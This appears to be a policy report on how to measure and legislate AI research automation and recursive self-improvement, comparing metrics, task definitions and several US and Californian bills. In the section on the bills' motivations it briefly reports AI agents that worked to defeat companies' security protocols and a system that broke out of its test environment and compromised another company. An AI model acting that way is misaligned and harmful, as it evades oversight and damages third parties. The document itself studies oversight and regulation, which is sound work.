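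A change in reviewing time is also ambiguous. If researchers used to spend ten hours a week checking agents' work and now spend two, the agents may be making fewer mistakes, or the researchers may have stopped reading carefully. Another proposed metric would help tell these apart. The company would take a random sample of AI-generated code and analyses, record who reviewed each item and how, and track defects found later. More defects at the same level of review would suggest that the work needs more oversight than it gets.

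| Metric | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | Money moving from pay to computing | Whether the computing runs agents or larger training runs |
| Researchers' time | People moving from writing code to directing and checking AI | Mental effort, or how good the checking is |
| Staff estimates of productivity | Differences between teams, such as safety and capabilities | The true size of the gain |
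| Survey on high-stakes decisions | Whether AI supplied the options, the analysis or the recommendation | Whether the decision was good; staff may also play down AI's part |
| Computing by purpose | Growth of in-house agents compared with customers' use | Whether more efficient models account for the change |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people doing the same work | Whether funding or the job market caused the change |
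| Permission lists | What AI may do without approval | Whether practice follows the written policy |

The number of researchers can rise as automation proceeds. Researchers become more valuable while they do the few tasks that AI can't yet do, so a company might hire more of them until shortly before it needs very few.

That possibility is part of a more general limit that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. AI could do almost all of the work while one remaining human task, such as choosing the research direction, kept progress slow. The metrics would already be high, so they would barely change when AI took over that last task, even though progress might speed up dramatically. A legislator who set a threshold on such a metric would get no distinct signal of the speedup.

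The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also compares spending on agents with labour costs and looks at where researchers spend their time, so at least one company finds both measurements practical. Two companies' results might still not be comparable, since each can draw up its own categories.

### Ten lines of research

Suppose a developer has ten lines of research, each with ten tasks, from choosing an experiment to acting on the result. AI leads two tasks in nine of the lines, perhaps writing the code and monitoring the runs, and all ten tasks in the remaining line.

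AI leads 9 × 2 + 10 = 28 of the 100 tasks. A law with a 50% trigger wouldn't apply, even though one research loop has closed. Pistillo and colleagues describe the same problem, in which people may still take part in most of a company's work on average while AI leads every task in one line of research.

Lowering the trigger doesn't solve this.

| Developer | AI-led tasks in each line | AI's share | Closed loops |
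|---|---|---|---|
| One line handed over, little AI elsewhere | 10 in one line, 2 in each of nine | 28% | 1 |
| One line handed over, no AI elsewhere | 10 in one line, 0 in each of nine | 10% | 1 |
| Moderate use everywhere | 3 in each of ten | 30% | 0 |
| Heavy use everywhere, people choose the experiments | 9 in each of ten | 90% | 0 |

With ten lines of ten tasks each, AI could lead anywhere from 10% to 90% of the tasks with or without closing a loop. With a hundred such lines, a developer could close a loop at a total of 1%. Anthropic's 26% therefore doesn't show whether AI leads every task in some part of the company's research. The finding that Claude doesn't work fully autonomously anywhere doesn't rule that out, because a loop can close at AL4, with a person still supervising.

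A closed loop isn't necessarily dangerous, because the tenth line might only tune software for a certain chip. The share of work delegated to AI would be the same if that line designed training methods, so a regulator would need to know the agents' permissions and computing budget to tell the two cases apart.

Pistillo and colleagues propose flagging closed loops, but a developer could avoid the flag because it decides which tasks belong to a line of research. If AI leads all ten tasks, the developer could add a weekly sign-off by a manager as an eleventh and report that AI leads ten out of eleven. The loop would then formally count as open, even if the sign-off had no effect on the research. A rule could address this by disregarding any human task that never changes what the agents do next. An inspector could judge this from the record of proposals that the manager rejected or altered.

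### Why the share of code is nearly used up

Claude's share of Anthropic's production code rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to over 80% in June 2026. Claude led under 1% of the company's research and development work in February 2026, so most of that rise may have happened while people still directed nearly everything. If a legislator had chosen the share of code as the measure in 2025, it would have covered most of its range before AI led much research. It could rise little further after that, however much the work changed, because a share that has reached 90% has only ten points left.

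Very different uses of AI can also produce a high code share. AI would write nearly all the code if engineers did all their programming with the coding agent in use C and approved every change, or if the agents in use E chose the research and started their own training runs.

The ratio of agent workdays to human workdays has no upper limit, so it can keep rising after a percentage measure nears 100%. But expressed as a share of all workdays, it is also getting close to its limit. When OpenAI's ratio rose from 3.1 to 5.7, the agents' share rose from 76% to 85%.

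A single project can also inflate the ratio. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's computer-checked solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, for which about 10,000 coordinated agents ran for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or 110,000 eight-hour agent-workdays. In a hypothetical research organisation of 2,000 people who each worked 20 days that month, the project would add 2.75 to the monthly ratio without any researcher handing over everyday work.

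### Moving the number by relabelling tasks

Shares based on tasks avoid some of these problems, but they depend on how the work is divided into tasks. If a line of research has ten tasks and AI leads five of them, all programming tasks, the share is 50%. The developer could reduce it to about 17% by counting the five programming tasks as one, even though everyone's work would stay the same.

- If it merged the five programming tasks into one called "implementation", AI would lead one task out of six, or 17%.
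- If it split the human task of approving results into five separate sign-offs, AI would lead five out of fourteen, or 36%.
- If it split one of the programming tasks into six, AI would lead ten out of fifteen, or 67%.

A company has a reason to choose the last of these if it wants to impress investors, and either of the others if it wants to stay below a legal threshold. It may want both at once. Chan and colleagues warn that developers could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that outsiders would struggle to check because developers collect the data.

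Relabelling tasks can be honest, since anyone who carefully maintains a task list will keep splitting tasks, which changes the total. If future AI systems make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, as Epoch AI thinks possible, a list based on today's work would leave out those methods.

A law could freeze the list of tasks for a few years and require the developer to recalculate older figures whenever the list changed. It could also weight each task by how long a person would need to do it, so that splitting a task would not change the measured share. Weighting by the time people actually spend would be a mistake, because people spend almost no time on a task once an agent takes it over, and automated tasks would nearly vanish from the total.

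### Doing the work, reviewing it and deciding on it

In their Handoff report, Pistillo and colleagues argue that existing figures mostly record how much work agents do, and that this is no longer the most useful thing to know. They use "Handoff" to mean a company's gradual delegation of all AI research functions to agents, and they divide it into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do and what to allow.

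Companies say they have delegated almost all task execution to AI. Review is also shifting to AI, since AI monitors check most agent activity and people see only a small selection. Decision-making has shifted least, because people still set the broad direction and approve the most consequential steps.

The report's summary goes further, inferring from the 26% that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, such as safety assessments and deployment, to AI. The figure doesn't support that, because at AL4 a person approves the output, and the report itself finds that such decisions remain under human control. OpenAI likewise states that its people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal part of its coding agents' output between January and August 2026. That small share is only modestly reassuring, because OpenAI measured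 output in tokens (pieces of text), and an agent could recommend a billion-dollar training run in one sentence.

The argument about where companies are heading is stronger. Suppose a project needs eight days of work and two days of waiting for human decisions. Removing the wait would shorten it from ten days to eight, a saving of 20%. If agents reduce the work to one day, removing the same wait would shorten the project from three days to one, a saving of 67%. As a company automates more of its work, it therefore saves a larger share of project time by removing the people who remain. The Next Web reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic by June 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input.

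For the review stage, the report proposes measuring how reliably monitors and people together catch problems, and how quickly people deal with the problems monitors find. Both measure how well review works, so a company couldn't improve its results just by having more people nominally involved.

Under the report's proposal, a company would disclose which decisions it commits to reserving for humans. Besides large training runs and deployments, these could include using a partly trained model as the basis for further development, shutting down agents, retiring a model, and pausing work because of a risk assessment. The company would also disclose how it ensures that people form their own judgement, and describe any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

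This approach doesn't require a measure of total work, which could be disputed. Whether an agent can approve a training run above a certain size has a yes-or-no answer, however many lines of research the company runs. In the ten-line example, a regulator would learn that agents decide what to do next in one line, which it couldn't have learned from the 28% figure. But a company could publish a short list of reserved decisions and keep to it while delegating everything else, so a legislature that cares about particular decisions would have to name them itself.

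### Whether a share can be a legal trigger

Turnover works as a legal threshold because accounting rules define it and auditors check it. No comparable rules or audits exist for the share of work delegated to AI. Of the measures discussed here, the capital share comes closest to being auditable, but it tracks delegation least closely. The share of tasks that AI leads tracks delegation more closely, but it depends on the developer's choice of task list and judge. Outside checks are possible but have so far been incomplete, as Anthropic's redactions to the METR study showed.

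Even a perfectly measured share would be a poor trigger for strict duties. The ten-line example shows that the share can be low when agents run a whole line of research and high when people make every important choice. A 50% trigger would miss use E if only a small team ran it, but would cover a company whose engineers all used the supervised coding agent in use C. It would also give developers a strong incentive to arrive at a figure below 50%.

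As with an uncertain capability test, an imprecise estimate of the share could still trigger a mild duty. For example, a law could let the regulator request a breakdown by line of research whenever the AI-led share rose by more than ten points between quarterly reports. Anthropic's share rose by at least 25 points in the six months to August 2026, so it must have risen by more than ten in at least one quarter. Under this rule, the company would have had to provide the breakdown if asked, but could have continued all its research. A rule based on change also depends less on the developer's starting share, provided the developer keeps the same task list and judge.

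Otherwise the share is more useful as something to report. Pistillo and colleagues propose their measures for a transparency standard, and Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of several metrics, possibly as industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect trade secrets but repeat the ten-line problem on a larger scale, because one company could delegate all its research to AI while the industry average stayed low. At least the regulator would need each company's figures.

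Along with any percentage, the report should state the unit, the total, the date and who or what assigned the ratings, and give a level for each category of task. It should also identify every line of research in which AI leads all the tasks, and state how much computing power those agents can use without asking permission. The stricter duties could begin when a developer lets agents make a decision that the law reserves for people. That trigger would apply to use E from the day the agents received permission to start training runs, even if they did only 1% of the company's work.

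## Bills and official proposals that name AI research automation

SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate a developer's in-house use of AI but don't single out AI research. Since August 2026, members of Congress, California officials and OpenAI have published texts that do, mostly under the name "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). RSI means AI systems designing and developing their own successors. The texts differ on how much of that work people can still do for it to count as RSI. On one reading, the term includes an engineer's code completion (use B), while on another it may leave out even agents that choose their own research and start their own training runs (use E).

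### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in August 2026. PRIA's bill-tracking page lists it as H.R. 10180, with the status "Introduced" and no recorded votes. The bill concerns the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that can evaluate AI models before deployment by agreement with their developers.

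NIST's director could sign such an agreement only on two conditions.

1. The developer must agree to disclose, if the director asks, how far AI contributed to building the system under test. This could include a metric that the company already keeps, an estimate of how much AI was used without human review, and the method behind the estimate.
2. The evaluation must test whether the system can itself carry out or assist AI research autonomously.

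The director would also have to track trends in that ability across AI systems. The bill sets no pass mark for the test and attaches no consequence to a high score.

The bill doesn't define AI research automation. It covers using AI to "facilitate or conduct research on or development of" a frontier system. The director decides which systems are frontier systems, so the 10^26 threshold doesn't apply. "Conduct" fits the agents in uses D and E. "Facilitate" is much broader and covers code completion and the coding agent in use C whenever engineers use them on the system's training software. It might even cover a staff assistant that tidied a memo about the training schedule, though not one that explained the travel policy. This breadth does little harm because the developer has to report the extent of AI's contribution, and a trivial contribution adds almost nothing to the total.

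The estimate of work "without human review" is more useful for telling the uses apart, but the bill doesn't define "review" either. In use D, people set a goal and later read what the agents found. The developer could truthfully estimate that none of the agents' work went unreviewed if reading the final report counts as review, but that nearly all of it went unreviewed if someone has to check each experiment.

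*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, says the bill gives federal evaluators "the authority" to request companies' internal figures. That description is generous, because the authority would come from a contract that a developer could decline to sign if it disliked the terms. The bill contains no penalty, so if a company signed and then withheld its figures, NIST's main remedy would probably be to end the agreement. The government could also lose tests it could otherwise have run, because the director would have to turn away a developer that offered its model for evaluation but refused the disclosures.

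The sponsors point out that the most advanced systems inside the companies "are not always the ones the public sees". Yet the bill's duties arise from an evaluation before deployment, which a company has little reason to request for a model it never means to deploy. Anthropic's "Model 2" would therefore not be tested for research ability. However, the disclosure covers any AI system that helped to build the one under test, so the director could ask about Model 2 if it had written training code for a model that Anthropic then submitted to NIST.

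### California's proposed power to cap self-improvement

Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, September 2026) led to a report from the state's Government Operations Agency two months later. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the report's recommendations. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing through training, development and deployment. It would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap "the development and use" of recursive self-improvement.

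The summary explains RSI as a scenario in which a model can "design its own successor without human input". Both parts of that phrase are a problem for drafters. "Can design" sets a capability threshold, which is hard to test. "Without human input" describes how the work is done and, read literally, excludes use D, because people supply the goal. It could also exclude use E if a manager had once told the agents to look for better training methods. A court would presumably ignore such a general instruction, but the phrase sets no standard for when an instruction is specific enough to matter.

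The same announcement also refers to "automated AI R&D and RSI" as two things that need transparency. That suggests a wider category for reporting and a narrower one for the cap, which would be sensible, but the announcement explains only the narrower one. If automated AI research meant work that AI leads while people supervise, the reporting duty would cover uses D and E and the broader assignments in use C, and the automation levels AL0 to AL5 could supply the missing scale.

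The independent testing doesn't depend on either term. It would begin during training, so it would apply even to a model that stayed in-house, whichever of the five uses the company planned for it.

None of these proposals is law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

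The events that prompted the two proposals were failures of control during testing, not AI research automation. The executive order cites AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols, and Whitesides's office cites a system that broke out of its test environment and compromised another company. These events show that developers can lose track of what an agent is doing, which is a reason to worry about research agents as well. But none of the agents was designing its successor, so a law that covered only self-improvement would not have applied to these events.

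### A cap on computing power and a compulsory wait

A more concrete Californian proposal followed on 7 December, the first day of the legislative session. State senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act with the backing of Attorney General Rob Bonta. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that leading developers can devote to recursive self-improvement and require them to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter.

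The developers would publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, including how they divide computing power between safety work and advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them.

Focal News describes the target as AI systems that build more capable successors, without specifying what part people may play. The size of the cap depends heavily on that part. In this invented example, a developer runs 100,000 chips, divided as follows. The last three columns show which work counts under three possible starting points.

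| Work | Chips | Any AI contribution | AI leads, with or without supervision | AI works without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50,000 | No | No | No |
| Experiments by engineers who use code completion (use B) | 12,000 | Yes | No | No |
| A training run that people planned, with code from a supervised agent (use C) | 30,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Experiments that agents design towards a set goal (use D) | 6,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
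| Agents that choose the research and start training runs (use E) | 2,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share that counts | | 50% | 8% | 2% |

A 10% cap would require the developer to cut its research computing by four fifths under the broadest definition but would require no change under the other two. The definition matters more than the cap, so an office that adjusted the cap every quarter but let companies set the definition would leave them the more important decision.

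A percentage cap also allows more computing power for self-improvement as a company grows. If this developer doubled the computing power that serves its customers, it would have 150,000 chips. A cap of 8% would then allow 12,000 chips for self-improvement instead of 8,000, even though the research would be no safer. The quarterly review could correct for this if the office looked at the number of chips as well as the percentage.

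The waiting period may turn out to be the better idea, because it limits how often a company can use one model to help train the next, without anyone having to measure who leads the research. If training takes 60 days, a company can complete about six rounds a year, or four with a 30-day wait after each round. If better methods cut training to 10 days, it could complete 36 rounds a year without the wait but only nine with it. The wait would therefore slow a fast developer much more than a slow one, and no improvement in training could take a company past about twelve rounds a year.

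The waiting period needs a definition of "new model". If every snapshot that staff use during training counted as a new model, the wait would never end, but if no snapshot counted, a company could avoid the wait by never declaring a model finished. The phrase "to train others" also needs explaining. A model that grades another model's answers during training is helping to train it, and an agent that starts training runs is clearly doing so too. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a model whose code completions an engineer accepts while working on the training software.

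CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls the limits "speed limits". On the same day, KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported a legislative package that would establish a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium needs a sharper definition than a cap because it makes borderline work either lawful or unlawful, whereas under a cap that work only uses up part of an allowance, and a company can leave a margin.

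### OpenAI's intern, researcher and self-improvement loop

OpenAI has drawn more distinctions than the legislators have, though its terms have no legal force. In September it announced that, by its own metrics, it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern. Fortune (2026) quotes the definition, "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", which is more modest than the name suggests. The definition fits the coding agent in use C, but fits use D only where people specify the experiments fairly closely.

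The next goal, set for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. Choosing the questions separates use E from use D. The goal doesn't specify a baseline for "less". A system that asked for approval once a day would meet this condition if its predecessor had asked every hour, so a company and a regulator could disagree for a long time about whether the goal had been met.

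Fortune describes recursive self-improvement separately from the automated researcher, as models designing and building the next generation with little human intervention. The two therefore differ partly in what they produce. Recursive self-improvement requires building a successor model, but an automated researcher might work only on cheaper ways to run existing models.

OpenAI's 21 September statement, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, says the company's goals include building an automated AI researcher and "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". OpenAI therefore uses "self-improvement" for a process that can include people, while the Californian announcement uses RSI only for one that excludes them. If OpenAI kept people in the loop, its research would not count as RSI under the Californian wording, however fast it went or little those people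 contributed.

*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the United States to lead on standards for both frontier and self-improving AI. Anyone writing an international standard around RSI would have to choose which of the two meanings to use.

OpenAI says people still set priorities and assess results, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. By that account, its current work would clearly meet any definition that requires only AI's help, but not one that requires people to be absent.

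### Several meanings of one phrase

Willison (2026), a software developer and widely read blogger, noticed that one of OpenAI's September posts used the abbreviation RSI (recursive self-improvement) without expanding it. He defines the term very broadly, as "when AI systems help train their successors". Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) likewise suggests that recursive self-improvement may already be under way, because AI has been used in AI design for years. Hashim and colleagues put the start much later, at the point where AI can autonomously train a more powerful successor.

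| Source | Meaning of recursive self-improvement | Part left to people | Uses it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | AI helps train its successors | Any | B to E, if the work is on training |
| Focal News, on the Becker bill | AI builds more capable successors | Not stated | D and E, perhaps C |
| Fortune | AI designs and builds the next generation | Little | E, perhaps D |
| Hashim and colleagues | AI can autonomously train a more powerful successor | None in the training | E |
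| Governor of California | A model can design its own successor | None | Perhaps E |

The entries for uses D and E assume that the agents' experiments lead to a new model. If the experiments only improve the tools around an existing model, the word "successor" excludes them all.

Congress may soon have to choose among these meanings of RSI. Hashim and colleagues report that a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Trahan outlined on 19 November, adds a category of catastrophic risk from RSI. If the revision keeps the bill's regular summaries of risk from internal use, large developers would have to address RSI in each one. A company that took RSI to mean a process without people could report that it had none. More members of Congress are also calling for an outright ban on RSI, which would prohibit ordinary programming tools if the ban used Willison's sense of the term.

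The proposals can now be compared by what each would make a developer do.

| Text | Term and whether it has a definition | Trigger | Duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | "Facilitate or conduct research"; no definition | An agreement with NIST to test a frontier system | Disclose AI's part in building the system, on request | Introduced in the U.S. House |
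| California agency's report, as the governor's office summarises it | RSI; a short explanation | A decision by the state to impose a cap | Stay under the cap | Recommendation |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | RSI; AI building more capable successors, as reported | Being one of the leading developers | Monthly reports, a cap on computing power, and a wait before new models train others | Introduced in the California Senate |
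| Revised FRONTIER Act | RSI, as a category of catastrophic risk | Not yet clear from the outline as reported | Probably to assess and report the risk | Outlined |
| OpenAI's statements | Intern and researcher, each with a short description | None | None | Company policy |

### Warning time and the early line

Whitesides argues that Washington is "essentially flying blind" about how fast companies are handing research over to AI. Harrigan wants NIST to track the change before the technology advances beyond the ability to measure it. Both arguments favor tracking early, while people still do most of the work, so that a regulator can watch AI's share change. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

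The case gets stronger if progress is about to speed up. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that automation could compress years of progress into months, because only some thousands of people now do frontier AI research, while a company can run copies of AI researchers in parallel, which could add the equivalent of millions more. If a year's progress took a month, a quarterly report would cover three years of change at the old pace. If the duty to report began only then, the first report would come after much of the change had happened.

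Another reason for starting early is that people may lose the ability to judge what they are told. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs the research non-profit AI Futures Project compared today's staff to managers of AI employees. After automation, they would be more like the board of a company made up entirely of AIs, and would depend on AI-generated explanations of what it was doing. A regulator would be one step further away, but could compare those explanations with records that people made while they still understood the work.

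A threshold that counts any AI contribution to research would be too low to serve as a warning. Anthropic's staff were already copying code from chatbots in 2023, so the company would have crossed it then, and presumably every other frontier developer would have soon afterwards. The threshold can still define who has to report, but regulators would have to look for warning signs in the figures reported.

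A threshold set at AI-led research would have been more informative, because AI led almost none of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026 and about a quarter by August. Kokotajlo gives companies about a 50% chance of automating AI research and development by the end of 2028. Hashim and colleagues report that recursive self-improvement could arrive as soon as next summer, depending on whom one asks. From August 2026, a regulator would have had roughly ten months to a little over two years before those dates. The forecasts are rough and don't describe quite the same event, so this range indicates only the scale.

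### Ordinary tools and the late line

The argument for waiting is that a broad definition would cover ordinary work. If AI has helped to design AI for years, as Semafor reports, such a definition would include much that nobody proposed to regulate when it began, such as an engineer accepting a line of code suggested by AI or a researcher asking a chatbot to explain an error message. A licence or computing cap that applied to this work would burden research without making it noticeably safer, and it might also push developers back to slower methods for safety research.

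Uncertainty about where automation leads supports the same conclusion. A legislator who agrees with the skeptics at the expert workshop behind CSET's report will want to intervene only if AI begins to build its successors without human involvement.

Anyone who wants a ban also needs to draw the line late, as the industry does, because no legislature is likely to ban code completion. The Californian announcement fits this pattern, since its most severe power is aimed at successors designed without human input. OpenAI would also be comfortable with that line for now, because it says people there still make the important decisions.

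The late line depends on the absence of human involvement, so a company can avoid crossing it with a token sign-off. A drafter could keep the line late and avoid this problem by naming a specific act, such as starting a training run for a successor model without a person's specific approval.

A legislature can also impose different duties at different stages, requiring reporting from the first substantial use of AI in research and reserving a cap or pause for the last stage. The timing of the legislation then matters as much as where it draws the line. New York's RAISE Act takes effect just over a year after the governor signed it, and the shortest forecast for RSI is less than a year away. If legislators waited to draft a cap until early reports showed that the last stage was near, the cap could easily take effect after that stage had begun. The Californian proposal avoids some of that delay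 by creating the power to impose a cap in advance and letting the state decide when to use it.

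## Who sets, changes and checks the definition

Even if a state can cap self-improving AI, someone must decide what the cap covers and revise that decision as the technology changes. The legislature can write the definition into the statute, a regulator can write it, or each developer can write its own. Many laws mix these methods. In SB 53, for example, the legislature set the threshold for training operations but let each developer decide what it means to use a model "extensively" in-house.

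### Statute, regulation or the developer's own words

Passing a statute takes a lot of time and political effort, but the Institute for Law & AI argues that a statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and is safe from some legal challenges that could defeat a regulation. An agency has specialist staff, can go into more detail and can amend its rules more easily. Legislators can get some of both advantages by putting a broad definition in the statute and telling an agency to write a detailed one.

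Definitions of fast-moving technology can go out of date quickly. In the 1990s, American export controls defined supercomputers by their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A rule based on how many hours an agent runs without human steering could fail in the same way, because a faster agent gets more done in an hour.

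Agencies can also be slow to change a definition, because a federal agency normally has to publish the proposed change, invite comments and answer them, which takes several months to several years. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. Congress can shorten these steps by statute, and an agency can skip some of them for good cause.

An agency must also show that it has the power to define the term. Until the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts now decide for themselves which reading is better. The Institute for Law & AI illustrates the change with a dispute over the term "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy defined the term to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that motors above 1 horsepower were too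 powerful to count as small. A court upheld the department's reading because it was reasonable, but the department would be less likely to win today.

"Extensively" is as vague as "small". Suppose a federal law required a review before extensive in-house use, and an agency ruled that 20 engineers with access to the training software was extensive. If the law didn't specify who defines the word, a developer could sue, and under *Loper Bright* the court would choose its own reading. Congress can avoid this by expressly authorizing a named agency to define the term. State courts follow their own rules on deferring to agencies, so *Loper Bright* doesn't directly limit New York's regulator.

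Even an explicit power may be too narrow. The Supreme Court now requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. The Institute for Law & AI imagines an agency that licenses models above a computing threshold and later discovers a new kind of AI system that is highly capable after little training. If the agency added a capability test to cover that system, a court might hold that Congress had not clearly authorised the change. An agency that extended a rule about released models to in-house research would face a similar risk. The risk would probably be greater for a ban than for a reporting requirement.

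For in-house AI, the legislature could sensibly define in statute the kind of decision that matters and leave the measurements to the regulator. The statute could apply when a developer lets an AI system start a large training run without a person's specific approval. The regulator could then define "large" and specify which records prove approval.

Developers know their own systems best and can change their criteria the same day a new tool arrives. This is part of the case for SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) describes as trusting companies to design their risk practices while government bodies verify the results. But each developer writes its own test for when a model is "substantially modified", so two developers could make the same change to their research agents and only one report it. A developer can also rewrite an inconvenient test, provided it publishes the new version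 within 30 days.

A developer can pass an outside audit even if its definitions are weak. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their own frameworks. If a framework defined a substantial change very narrowly, the auditor could truthfully report that the company had complied. The bill reduces this problem by having the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

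The Under Secretary would also write the criteria for a "substantial modification" to a model within 180 days of the bill becoming law. That is better than letting each developer write its own, but the criteria would have to stay within the bill's definition of the term, which leaves out new permissions for in-house agents.

### If research automation needs less computing power

Suppose a developer finds a method that lets a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations choose research directions and start training runs, as in use E. That amount of compute is a twentieth of the American threshold and half of the European one.

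Research automation could itself bring this about. The following figures are invented to illustrate how. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a twentyfold reduction would take about 2.7 years. If AI made methods improve three times as fast, it would take about 11 months, which is less time than many regulations take to write. The mechanism is plausible, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that automated research could make training compute a worse proxy for capability by finding more efficient designs.

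Under SB 53 the new model would not be a frontier model, so a developer with no larger model would have no duties at all. A developer with larger models would have duties for those, but not for using this one in-house. The developer's self-written test for substantial modification wouldn't change this, because it applies only to frontier models.

Only the California Legislature can change the number, but *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. *California SB 53* (2025) says that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

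The FRONTIER Act's July text would let the Under Secretary "increase" the computing threshold but not lower it. This would allow the official to exempt ordinary models as cheaper computing pushes more of them past 10^26 operations, without letting the agency extend its own reach. However, the same section would require the official to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency. If a model below the threshold became dangerous, the official would need to lower the threshold to meet that requirement, but would have no power to do so. The bill's emergency orders wouldn't help either, because they also apply only to frontier models.

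The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, allows more flexibility in what a new definition can contain but sets a stricter procedure for adopting it. The Secretary of Energy could propose any new definition, including one with a lower computing threshold or no computing test. It would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which requires passage by both houses and normally the president's signature.

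| Arrangement | Who can change the threshold | The new model's position |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice | Outside the law until a new statute |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Under Secretary, upward only | Outside the law until Congress amends it |
| S. 2938 | The Secretary of Energy proposes and Congress approves | Outside the law until Congress approves |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission could lower the threshold or designate the model, if the act covers in-house models |

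The European arrangement handles this example best, but it gives an unelected body the most power. Congress could get much of the same benefit while delegating less power by letting an official lower the threshold only for models that can start training runs without approval. A bank's customer-service model would then stay outside the law however low the official set the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the problem by defining the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A large developer would stay covered even if its new model needed little computing. Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but courts have long experience with that tactic. A more serious gap is that the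 definition would miss a small company that obtains the efficient method and never spends $1 billion. A spending limit also doesn't distinguish the staff assistant in use A from the agents in use E, so the law would still need a separate test to determine which uses it covers.

### The circularity argument

A regulator normally establishes that it has jurisdiction over a company's activity, demands information, judges whether the company has complied and then enforces the law. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence fails for in-house AI. To establish jurisdiction, the regulator needs to know how much computing power the company used to train a model, what the model can do and how the company uses it. But the regulator often can't demand those facts until it has established jurisdiction.

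S. 2938 would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for not taking part in the federal testing programme, even if the developer had never released its model. But the Department of Energy might not know whom to fine when a model is used only in-house.

The argument is stronger for systems than for companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. A regulator could probably name most of them from news coverage, but it could not learn that way that one of them had recently let its agents start training runs.

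New York's registration rule addresses the easier part of the problem, which is identifying the developers. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement without being asked and renew it every two years. But the statement doesn't list in-house systems, and a company whose research agents run on a model below the threshold doesn't have to file if it has no larger model. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly renewal, but its form covers only names, offices, owners and contacts, not models.

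Employees could fill some of the gap. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, but its whistleblower protections cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed unapproved training runs might not be protected. Kwon and Casper find no equivalent protections in the RAISE Act.

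A legislature could extend registration from companies to particular uses of AI. The developer would have to notify the regulator when it first let an AI system make a decision that the law reserves for people. The regulator would not need to suspect a problem to find out, though it would still depend on the developer's honesty.

### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues list what they think developers should report about models that do privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining training software.

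| Category | Main disclosures |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How in-house models relate to public ones and where they are stronger; scores on a few research benchmarks; their share of the computing used to run models in-house |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models run without human steering; the proportion of changes to training software that a human expert reviews, and how |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; attempts to defeat them; results of misalignment tests |
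| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for staff; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour; how often the company reviews its practices |

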